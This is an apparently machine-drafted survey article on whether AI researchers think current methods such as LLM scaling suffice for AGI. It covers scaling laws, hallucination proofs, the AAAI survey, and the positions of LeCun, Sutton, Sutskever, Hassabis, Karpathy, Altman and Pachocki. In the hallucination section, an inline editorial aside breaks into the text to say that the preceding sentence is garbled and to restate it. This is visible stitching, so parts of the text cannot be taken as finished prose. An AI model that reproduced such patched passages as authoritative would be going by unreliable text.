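# Do machine-learning researchers acknowledge the limits of current methods? Public statements and survey evidence

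## What it means to acknowledge a limit

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires an ability from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its best-known product is the large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Several prominent researchers think the limits of current methods will keep them from producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Other prominent researchers disagree. How the rest of the field divides is partly an empirical question, but the answer depends heavily on the exact claim researchers are asked to agree with.

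### How language models are trained, and what scaling is

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

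The resulting model can continue a text fluently, but it makes a poor assistant, so developers add a second stage called post-training. They train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

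Scaling means improving a system with more computing power, data and parameters (the weights are parameters) while keeping the method much the same. Interest in it rests on a regularity. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recount, Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020 that a model's prediction error, its "loss", falls as a power law in the computing power that developers spend on training. In symbols, L ≈ a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C the computing power, and a and b are constants that one fits to the data. Each doubling of C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−b). (The review comes from RAND, a research organisation; language models drafted most of its text and the researchers checked it.)

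A falling loss means only that a model is getting better at predicting text. Some researchers came to expect general intelligence from it because larger models also improved at medicine, law and programming, though nobody had trained them separately for each. These researchers argue that if the power law has held over several orders of magnitude, there is no principled reason for it to fail at the next one, and that a system that gets better at everything at once is probably learning something general. The argument could fail in two ways. The loss curve may flatten for lack of data or money, or it may continue without leading to AGI, since nobody has established how loss relates to general intelligence.

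The definition of AGI also matters. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Sarma and colleagues require a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also describe a stricter psychological definition, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores systems on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 57% under this definition, with severe deficits in long-term memory. A researcher could, without contradiction, think current methods are sufficient to meet the economic definition but not the psychological one.

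### Four claims that are easy to run together

When somebody says that today's methods have limits, they may be asserting any of the following:

1. Systems now fail at something.
2. The method causes the failure.
3. Scaling will not remove it.
4. Current approaches are therefore insufficient for AGI.

Claim 4 follows from claim 3 only if AGI requires the missing ability and nothing else in the current toolkit can supply it.

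Hallucinations, the field's term for false statements made with confidence, show how much the claims can differ. Hardly anyone disputes claim 1. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". In the research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

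The same paper supports a version of claim 2. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier task, that of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated around the threshold. For birthdays the second term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the authors argue that δ is small after pretraining. So where the data contain no pattern by which to sort true from false, the model must err. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get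 at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This result applies to models fresh from pretraining. It doesn't apply to a model that always answers "I don't know", which makes no errors but is useless. The proof covers any model fitted to the distribution of text, whatever its architecture, although OpenAI's post traces the errors to next-word prediction. People who say that "the method" causes hallucination may therefore mean quite different methods.

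Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive post-training because of how language models are tested. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing raises a model's expected score. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Errors fell by nearly two thirds without any gain in accuracy, but the models differ in more than their readiness to abstain, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

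Opinions differ on claim 3. OpenAI accepts that no model of any size will reach 100% accuracy, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. In 2024, Xu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* describes their proof, which adapts Cantor's diagonal argument to show that for any LLM there are solvable problems it can't learn. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise argues that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed.

 

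(That last sentence is garbled and should read: *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* likewise holds that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination.)

Much of the conflict with Xu and colleagues comes from their definition of hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises their proof as counting any mismatch between a computable model and a computable true answer as a hallucination. By that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination too. The argument concerns computable models in general, which would seem to include any AGI that runs on a computer, so it can't show that LLMs in particular fall short of AGI.

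A researcher can therefore accept claim 1, and even claims 2 and 3, while rejecting claim 4. One reason for doing so is that people make things up as well. Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, quotes Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that confabulations are "exactly what people do". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, rejects the comparison. The two agree that the failure exists and disagree about what it reveals. Hinton evidently doesn't regard it as a barrier to very capable AI: Fortune (2026) reports him warning in March that technology companies had no meaningful plan for what follows superintelligence. (That warning leaves open which methods would produce it.)

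### The limits that critics most often allege

Besides hallucination, critics point to the following limits, and each can appear in any of the four claims.

- Systems are unreliable more generally. They make basic errors of fact and logic, sometimes in the middle of work that is otherwise expert.
- They generalise weakly, which is to say that they do worse on cases unlike their training data. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* reports that merely switching the order of items in a query can produce a wildly incorrect answer.
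- They lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training has ended without losing what they learned before. Developers instead update models periodically and connect them to outside sources of recent facts.
- They plan poorly over long tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that lose track of their progress, and notes that a website's pop-up advertisement can derail a whole task.
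- They need enormous amounts of data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used up the stock of high-quality public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032.
- They have no model of the physical world, in the sense of an internal grasp of how objects behave and what actions lead to. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has pressed this objection in most detail.

### "Current approaches" is a moving target

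In 2022 "current approaches" meant, roughly, pretraining a large network on text and then adjusting it to follow instructions. From 2024 developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems step by step before answering. They also gave models tools, such as web browsers and memory, and built agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. By 2026 all of this was ordinary practice.

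These additions make it harder to separate scaling from new methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. It notes that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests. A sceptic who said in 2022 that bigger language models would not be enough was right in one sense, since developers did add something. But an optimist can reply that the additions were modest and that the underlying network is of the same kind. Sarma and colleagues' categories are hard to separate for the same reason. Their "scaling maximalists" allow for incremental improvements in algorithms, while the nearer "paradigm shift advocates" call for targeted innovations, and it isn't obvious where one ends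 and the other begins.

Claims about what current systems can't do go out of date even faster. The same safety report, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, put the best systems at 50% success on software tasks lasting just over two hours. That December, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated nearly five hours for a newer model. Opinions about limits therefore need dates, because two people who gave opposite answers in 2022 and 2026 may not have disagreed.

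### What would count as evidence of agreement

Asking whether researchers "acknowledge" the limits of current methods assumes that the limits are real, since people can only acknowledge what is true. It implies that anyone who denies claim 3 or claim 4 is refusing to admit the truth, when they may simply interpret the evidence differently. It is fairer to ask who agrees with which claim, about which systems, and when.

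Public statements show what a particular person thinks and, often, why, but not how common the view is, because journalists and audiences seek out prominent people and emphatic views. Speakers also have interests at stake. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most heavily in AI often announce the earliest dates for AGI, and some critics, such as LeCun, are developing rival methods.

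Surveys are better suited to measuring how common a view is, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't and that the question is clear. In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This result is relevant to something close to claim 4, but those respondents may disagree about which limit is responsible.

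Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are even less direct evidence, because the date alone doesn't show whether a researcher thinks current methods are sufficient. A researcher who fully accepts claim 4 may give an early date because she expects new methods soon. Another may think current methods are sufficient but give a late date because she expects shortages of chips or electricity.

Research papers usually report failures of particular systems, which supports claim 1, and sometimes trace a cause, which supports claim 2. A proof can establish claim 3, but only under its own definitions, as the dispute over hallucination shows. Tests establish claim 1 for the models tested. To bear on claim 3, they have to track the same failure across successively larger models, and even then a rising score may reflect test questions that leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues think researchers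 have not yet solved the problem of designing tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between known examples.

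## Leading researchers who say current methods are not enough

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis have each said publicly that the methods behind today's AI systems won't be enough to reach AGI. All four helped develop those methods, so their doubts carry more weight than an outsider's would. They give different reasons, some of which conflict and several of which predate LLMs, though news reports tend to treat the four as one camp.

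### Marcus's list of 2018

The best-known early list of limits comes from Gary Marcus, then at New York University. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten shortcomings of the technique, which uses neural networks with many layers:

1. It needs huge amounts of data.
2. What it learns transfers poorly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause within a clause.
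4. It struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid.
5. Its workings are opaque.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
7. It doesn't distinguish causes from correlations.
8. It presumes a stable world.
9. Nobody can fully trust its answers. (One network took a lightly defaced stop sign for a speed limit sign.)
10. It is hard to engineer with.

Marcus regards much of this list as forms of one problem. He encountered it in 1997, when he trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then got some new even numbers right but every odd number wrong, giving f(15) = 14, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Adding units and layers didn't help.

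He argues that the deep networks of 2017 had the same weakness on a larger scale, and could interpolate between their training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. He cites an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages given to sixteen question-answering systems, and mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In another experiment, researchers at Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the video game Breakout, and a system that had learned to play the game failed.

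All this supports claims 1 and 2, and Marcus infers claim 4, writing that to reach AGI "we need to look to different kinds of solutions". On claim 3, he concedes that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but he objects that data are never infinite. He prefers a hybrid in which deep learning handles perception and symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and variables, handle inference. A rule such as f = ma gives the right answer for any mass and acceleration, whether or not anyone has tried those values before.

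Most of the systems Marcus had in mind sorted inputs into categories after training on labelled examples. Large language models need no labels for pretraining, since the next word of the text serves as the answer. Marcus considered this kind of learning, using the example of a network that predicts the next frame of a video. He expected the main problems to remain, but he had no large language model on which to test that.

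*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) uses the list as the starting point for a general assessment of the field. Other researchers shared some of Marcus's doubts in 2017. He quotes François Chollet, then at Google, as saying that in vision and speech "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". This is part of claim 3, limited to two fields, and it doesn't mention AGI. According to Marcus, Chollet's 2017 textbook also makes much the same point about generalisation as he does. In 2019 Chollet built a test based on that point, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which uses visual puzzles to measure how well a system learns an unfamiliar task. Chollet's own remedy combines neural networks with a search through possible programs, which is similar to Marcus's hybrid. Marcus also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of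 back-propagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in a network, though Hinton has since taken the opposite side of the argument.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also argued that deep learning was incomplete, in a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. He borrowed from psychology the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2), and said that deep learning had so far achieved only the first. He wanted neural networks themselves to learn deliberate reasoning, by discovering the variables and causal relations that people reason with, rather than to add the symbolic methods of earlier decades. In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) listed Bengio among the prominent scientists who warn about the dangers of powerful AI. Those warnings don't contradict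 the lecture, because he could have been right about the systems of 2019 and still think that developers have since supplied some of what was missing. An obvious candidate is the step-by-step reasoning that they have trained into LLMs since 2024.

### LeCun: language is the easy part

LeCun published his alternative before ChatGPT existed. *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a position paper, asks how machines could learn to represent the world, predict and act "largely by observation", how they could reason and plan, and how they could do so at several levels of abstraction and over several time scales. His design still uses neural networks, and every module in it is differentiable, so the usual training procedure could in principle apply to all of it.

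The central component is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the system took a certain action. LeCun's design for it is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns an observation x, such as a few seconds of video, into a compact description s(x), and another does the same for what comes next, y. A predictor then estimates s(y) from s(x), and training reduces the distance between the estimate and s(y). Training must also stop the networks from giving every input the same description, which would make prediction trivial. The system never has to reproduce y itself, so if the descriptions leave out the fluttering of leaves on a tree, it doesn't have to predict how each leaf will move. To plan, the system tries out possible actions in the world model and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

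LeCun's statements about LLMs have grown stronger. In February 2025, while he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (Barfield). Because of the word "just", someone who expects LLMs to succeed with a few additions could agree with that statement. By January 2026, he was saying that neither LLMs nor training on text alone would ever produce human-level intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In July, at the RAISE summit, he explained why he considers LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September, the French outlet Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In these later statements, he makes all four claims.

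LeCun's reason is that the physical world is harder to handle than language, because most of what happens in it is much less predictable than text. In IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆*, a Chinese report of his remarks in Seoul in October 2026, he accepts that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he says nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that drives itself everywhere, even though any teenager can learn to drive in hours.

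He backs this up with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported in November 2026. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each, which comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes, or nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

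16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

So a small child has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models take in from text.

The arithmetic is correct, but its implications are unclear. A megabyte of vision isn't obviously worth a megabyte of text, since what we see changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else without this data. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to training on text alone, and is no reason to think that a model much like today's would fail if developers trained it on enough video. To show that, LeCun needs his other argument, that predicting raw video is a mistake. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report of his talk at a computer-vision conference in September 2026, says in its headline that predicting pixels is a false problem. The case against LLMs as such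 therefore depends a good deal on whether JEPA, or something like it, turns out to work better.

LeCun has a stake in the answer because he left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which develops world models. But the position paper is three years older than the company, so he is very unlikely to have adopted the opinion to sell its product.

### Sutton: no goal and no experience

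Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, explained his objection to LLMs in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The episode listing (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Richard Sutton*, 2025) gives the publication date as 26 September 2025, and the episode's title attributes to him the view that LLMs are a dead end. In the transcript (Patel, *Richard Sutton*), he says that LLMs have no goal and that going without one is "exactly starting in the wrong place".

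Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A system with a goal can find out whether an action was right, because the action either brings reward or doesn't. He argues that an LLM instead learns from examples of what people said in a given situation. When it is in use, it has no way to find out whether it said the right thing, so it has nothing to learn from. Sutton calls this a lack of ground truth.

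Patel objected, suggesting that predicting the next word is itself a goal. Sutton replied that it can't be a real one, because predicting words doesn't change anything in the world. Patel had already pointed out that a model will often notice halfway through a maths problem that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton didn't count this as learning from surprise. His standard seems to be a lasting change in the network, which a single conversation doesn't produce. Patel's best example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level. Sutton conceded that such a system does in a way have the goal of finding a proof. But he said a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the world by acting.

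That concession matters because developers now apply reinforcement learning to nearly all leading LLMs, so "no goal" fairly describes pretraining but is doubtful as a description of the finished product. Sutton's complaint that LLMs stop learning after training still stands. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, such as the habits of the particular people it will work with. He wants the system to store that knowledge in its weights as it works, whereas present LLMs can only hold it in their context window.

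He also argues that deep learning has no mechanism for generalising well. In his view, training finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, but when several solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours those that carry over to new cases. When a network does generalise well, he says, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. As evidence, he points out that training a network on something new often erases what it learned before.

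The alternative he proposes is an agent with four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component keeps track of the present situation, and a model of the world predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets the agent learn long before the final outcome. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and the rise itself reinforces the move. In the simplest version of this method, temporal difference learning, the agent updates its estimate V(s) for a situation s after each step:

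V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, γ says how much future reward counts, and α sets the speed of learning. The term in square brackets is the surprise. If things turn out better than V(s) predicted, V(s) goes up. Sutton's objection to LLMs is, in effect, that once they are in use they have no such term.

Sutton admits that nothing in principle rules out starting from an LLM and adding all this. His objection comes from history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, he observed that methods that build in human knowledge do well at first and then lose to general methods that make better use of computing power. He thinks LLMs partly fit both descriptions, since they use huge amounts of computation but get all their knowledge from people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved on its predecessor by learning from its own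 games without human ones. The parallel is attractive but limited, because chess and Go have exact rules that let a program play itself millions of times, and the real world has no equivalent. Later in the interview, Sutton himself calls the bitter lesson an observation about one period of 70 years that needn't hold for the next 70.

### Karpathy and Sutskever: on the same road, with work to do

About three weeks after interviewing Sutton, Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thinks AGI "remains at least a decade away". In the transcript, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy is talking about agents that could be employed like an intern. He says they don't yet work well enough. They can't operate a computer properly, they handle too few kinds of input, and they don't remember what you tell them. He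 says, "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues."

This is claim 1, with an estimate of how long the fixes will take. Karpathy calls the problems tractable, and he used such agents every day. When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy cited his intuition after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and said a decade is what it feels like if he averages it out. He deserves credit for saying so, but the number has become famous and has no other basis.

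Karpathy says that pretraining both fills a network with knowledge and develops its machinery for solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge gets in the way, because models rely on it and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to find ways to remove some of it while keeping what he calls the cognitive core.

Sutskever goes further, and told Patel in November 2025 that current work "will go some distance and then peter out". He was chief scientist of OpenAI and has since founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. At NeurIPS in December 2024 he had predicted that pretraining as developers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing and there is only one internet to train on. In his account of the field's history, given in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, developers focused on research until 2020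 and on scaling until 2025, and are now returning to research with bigger computers. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

It bothers him that models do very well on hard tests and then fail at simple things. A model asked to fix a bug can introduce another, then bring back the first when the second is pointed out. He suggests that developers let the published tests influence which tasks they choose for reinforcement learning, often without meaning to. He compares the resulting models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and who will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100.

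Sutskever thinks a more basic fact underlies this, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He grants that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, and that if they do, machines could have one too. This argument assumes that mathematics doesn't draw much on older abilities such as language and spatial reasoning, and he offers no evidence for that. He also allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the gap harder to close.

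Sutskever says he has opinions about a better way of learning but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He does expect value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but adds that anything possible with them is possible without them, only more slowly. He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

The interview drew headlines about the end of scaling, and Sutskever clarified his position on X later that week. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he "walks back" his comments, saying that scaling will keep bringing improvements and progress won't stall, though "something important" will still be missing. He did retreat from "peter out", but he had already told Patel that current systems would keep improving without becoming what he was looking for, so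 the core of his view, claim 4, didn't change.

### Hassabis and the Davos exchange

Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI and that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" to get there. He named gaps in learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning, Kahn reports. He put AGI five to ten years away.

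Kahn introduces Hassabis and LeCun as experts who assert that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, but Hassabis's remarks are milder. He expects AGI to come from something not built exactly like today's models, which could include an LLM with additions. LeCun, who spoke elsewhere in Davos, wants a completely different approach and complained that the industry is "completely LLM-pilled", with everybody in Silicon Valley "digging the same trench".

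Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Elsewhere, Sam Altman of OpenAI has gone further and suggested that AI is already moving past AGI. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as having all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He points out that systems can now tackle conjectures other people have made, but thinks coming up with an important new one is much harder. He and Amodei also disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2028, since Nobel-level research presumably requires some of that creativity too.

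### Where the diagnoses conflict

The table uses the four claims from the first section. Each entry refers to the methods of its own time.

| Person | Date | Claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | December 2017 | Part of claim 3: diminishing returns in vision and speech | Neural networks plus a search through programs |
| Marcus | January 2018 | 1, 2 and 4; 3 because data are finite | Deep learning plus symbolic methods |
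| Bengio | December 2019 | 1 and 4: deliberate reasoning is missing | Neural networks that learn causal variables and reason with them |
| LeCun | 2022 to 2026 | All four, in his later statements | World models that learn largely from video |
| Sutton | September 2025 | All four | Agents that learn continually from their own actions |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | 1, with about a decade of work ahead | Continual learning; a "cognitive core" with less stored knowledge |
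| Sutskever | November 2025 | 1, 3 and 4; unsure of the cause | A better learning principle, which he hasn't disclosed |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 1 and 4 | One or two breakthroughs |

Several people in the table accept claim 4, which covers both the opinion that LLMs need something more and the opinion that they are the wrong thing to build on. Sutton and LeCun hold the second opinion. Karpathy rejects it based on his experience in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on agents that learned to use web pages by trial and error with a keyboard and mouse. The agents almost never received a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of an LLM, and Karpathy concludes that the language model has to come first. He also doubts Sutton's comparison with animals, because a zebra can run within minutes of birth, an ability it gets from evolution rather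 than experience. He sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Sutton can reply that relying on what is convenient now is the mistake he described in his bitter lesson. An agent that learned from experience alone and overtook the ones built on LLMs would do much to settle the question.

LeCun and Sutton agree more than their slogans suggest, since both want a model that predicts the consequences of actions. LeCun's abstract, which Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, lists intrinsic motivation among the ingredients, and Sutton would like part of an agent's reward to come from understanding its surroundings better. But they disagree about whether most of the learning will come from watching, as LeCun expects, or from doing, as Sutton expects. A company would therefore collect video if it agreed with LeCun, or put agents to work and let them make mistakes if it agreed with Sutton.

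LeCun and Sutskever disagree about how much data children get. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in a large amount, and he argues that LLMs get the wrong kind. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, and that a five-year-old, who spends most of the time at home, sees little variety. He thinks the problem is that models learn too little from the data they get. Which of them is right depends on whether one counts bytes or distinct experiences. More video would help if LeCun is right, but might do very little if Sutskever is.

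Marcus has claimed that the field now agrees with him, and the weaknesses other researchers describe do overlap considerably with those on his list. Hassabis also lists the need for large amounts of data, and it is nearly central to Sutskever's argument. Poor transfer is a main complaint of both Sutskever and Sutton. LeCun's levels of abstraction resemble Marcus's point about hierarchical structure, and his demand that systems predict the results of their actions resembles Marcus's point about causes. Sutton, Karpathy, Sutskever and Hassabis all call for continual learning, which addresses Marcus's worry about a changing world. The others say little about opacity and difficult engineering, Marcus's more practical complaints, when discussing AGI.

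These researchers disagree about prior knowledge. Marcus wants designers to build in more of it, along with symbols and rules. Sutton thinks methods that rely on built-in human knowledge always lose in the end, and says general methods such as search and learning have "totally won" against symbolic ones. Karpathy wants to take knowledge out. When Patel mentioned that value functions might be hard to learn, Sutskever answered that there is nothing deep learning can't do. Yet several of them would give the same answer as Marcus if a survey asked whether current methods are enough.

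Sutton calls himself "in some sense a contrarian" and says he is content to be out of step with his field for decades. LeCun says his opinion of LLMs made him unpopular at Meta. So the two who reject LLMs as a foundation don't claim to speak for most people who build AI systems. Barfield reports that a majority of academics appears to back LeCun, but the evidence is the AAAI survey, which asked only about scaling up current approaches. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to AFP that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, opinions at companies and universities will differ even when both groups are looking at the same evidence.

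## Leading researchers who disagree or have changed their minds

Researchers who think current methods may be enough for AGI seldom say that a bigger LLM will get there by itself. Most expect further additions of the kind developers have been making since 2024. They argue that nothing fundamental is missing or, more recently, that AI could find whatever is missing.

### The claim that AGI already exists

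Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice president at Google Research, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook, rejected claim 4 altogether in October 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Noema, they argued that that year's LLMs had achieved the most important parts of AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument depends on the word "general". Older AI systems each did one thing, such as playing chess or translating. An LLM can discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from instructions. The two compare LLMs to ENIAC, the 1945 electronic computer, which was far slower and less reliable than later computers but was already general-purpose. They accept that LLMs make mistakes (claim 1). They attribute much of the resistance to their view to motives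 such as loyalty to rival theories and a belief in human uniqueness.

Discussing the sceptics' motives doesn't answer their evidence. Most people take AGI to mean competence as well as breadth, and in 2023 LLMs were much worse than a capable adult at many of the tasks they could attempt. The comparison with ENIAC is also less reassuring than it looks, because a general machine can still need new methods to become good. ENIAC's operators first programmed it by rewiring it, but engineers soon switched to programs stored in memory, then replaced the vacuum tubes. Marcus and Ernest Davis replied within weeks that reports of AGI's birth were greatly exaggerated.

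### Altman, before and after reasoning models

Sam Altman has been on both sides of this question. At the Cambridge Union in November 2023, he said that developers could push LLMs a good deal further but would need another breakthrough to reach AGI, because a system that learns to imitate human text won't discover new physics. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

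Between Altman's two statements, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on answers that people have already written down, so it partly meets Altman's objection. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the first results that made the company confident of scaling such models came in mid-2023. Altman may have had this work in mind when he spoke in Cambridge. If so, his two statements are compatible, and the breakthrough he asked for was already under way.

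Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Each equal step in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, which a sceptic would call diminishing returns. Altman answers that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the economic value of extra intelligence grows faster than its cost. But the formula leaves out any ability that more resources can't produce, so it assumes that claim 3 is false and can't be an argument against it.

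When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he also told reporters that it still lacked something quite important, because it didn't keep learning while people used it. Sutton and Hassabis name the same gap. His statements of September 2026 are about how fast companies should go, and leave open which methods will get them there. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

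### Pachocki and Amodei: systems that help build their successors

Pachocki comes closest to a direct answer. In an essay he published on 6 September 2026, he says that, based on internal results, he strongly expects the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. If development continues on its current path, he expects capability jumps in the next few years at least as large as those since 2023, so he rejects claim 3, at least for that period.

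Pachocki also makes claim 4 less important than it sounds. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), he says that the intelligence produced by scaling deep learning isn't directly comparable to human intelligence. He argues that an AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". A critic could therefore be right that LLMs will never be AGI in the strict sense and still be badly wrong about what they will do.

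Pachocki does acknowledge one difficulty that resembles the critics' complaints. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki regards generalisation as the fundamental challenge of alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. Developers can't train a model on every situation, so they need its values to carry over to situations it wasn't trained on. Sutskever has a similar worry about whether models' abilities carry over.

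The argument's weak point is its evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the internal results, just as nobody can inspect Sutskever's undisclosed principle. OpenAI did release some measurements on the same day. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation now gets 3.1 days of work from agents for every day a person works, and that by mid-August the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on running models. These figures show how heavily OpenAI's researchers rely on AI, but not how much faster the research goes.

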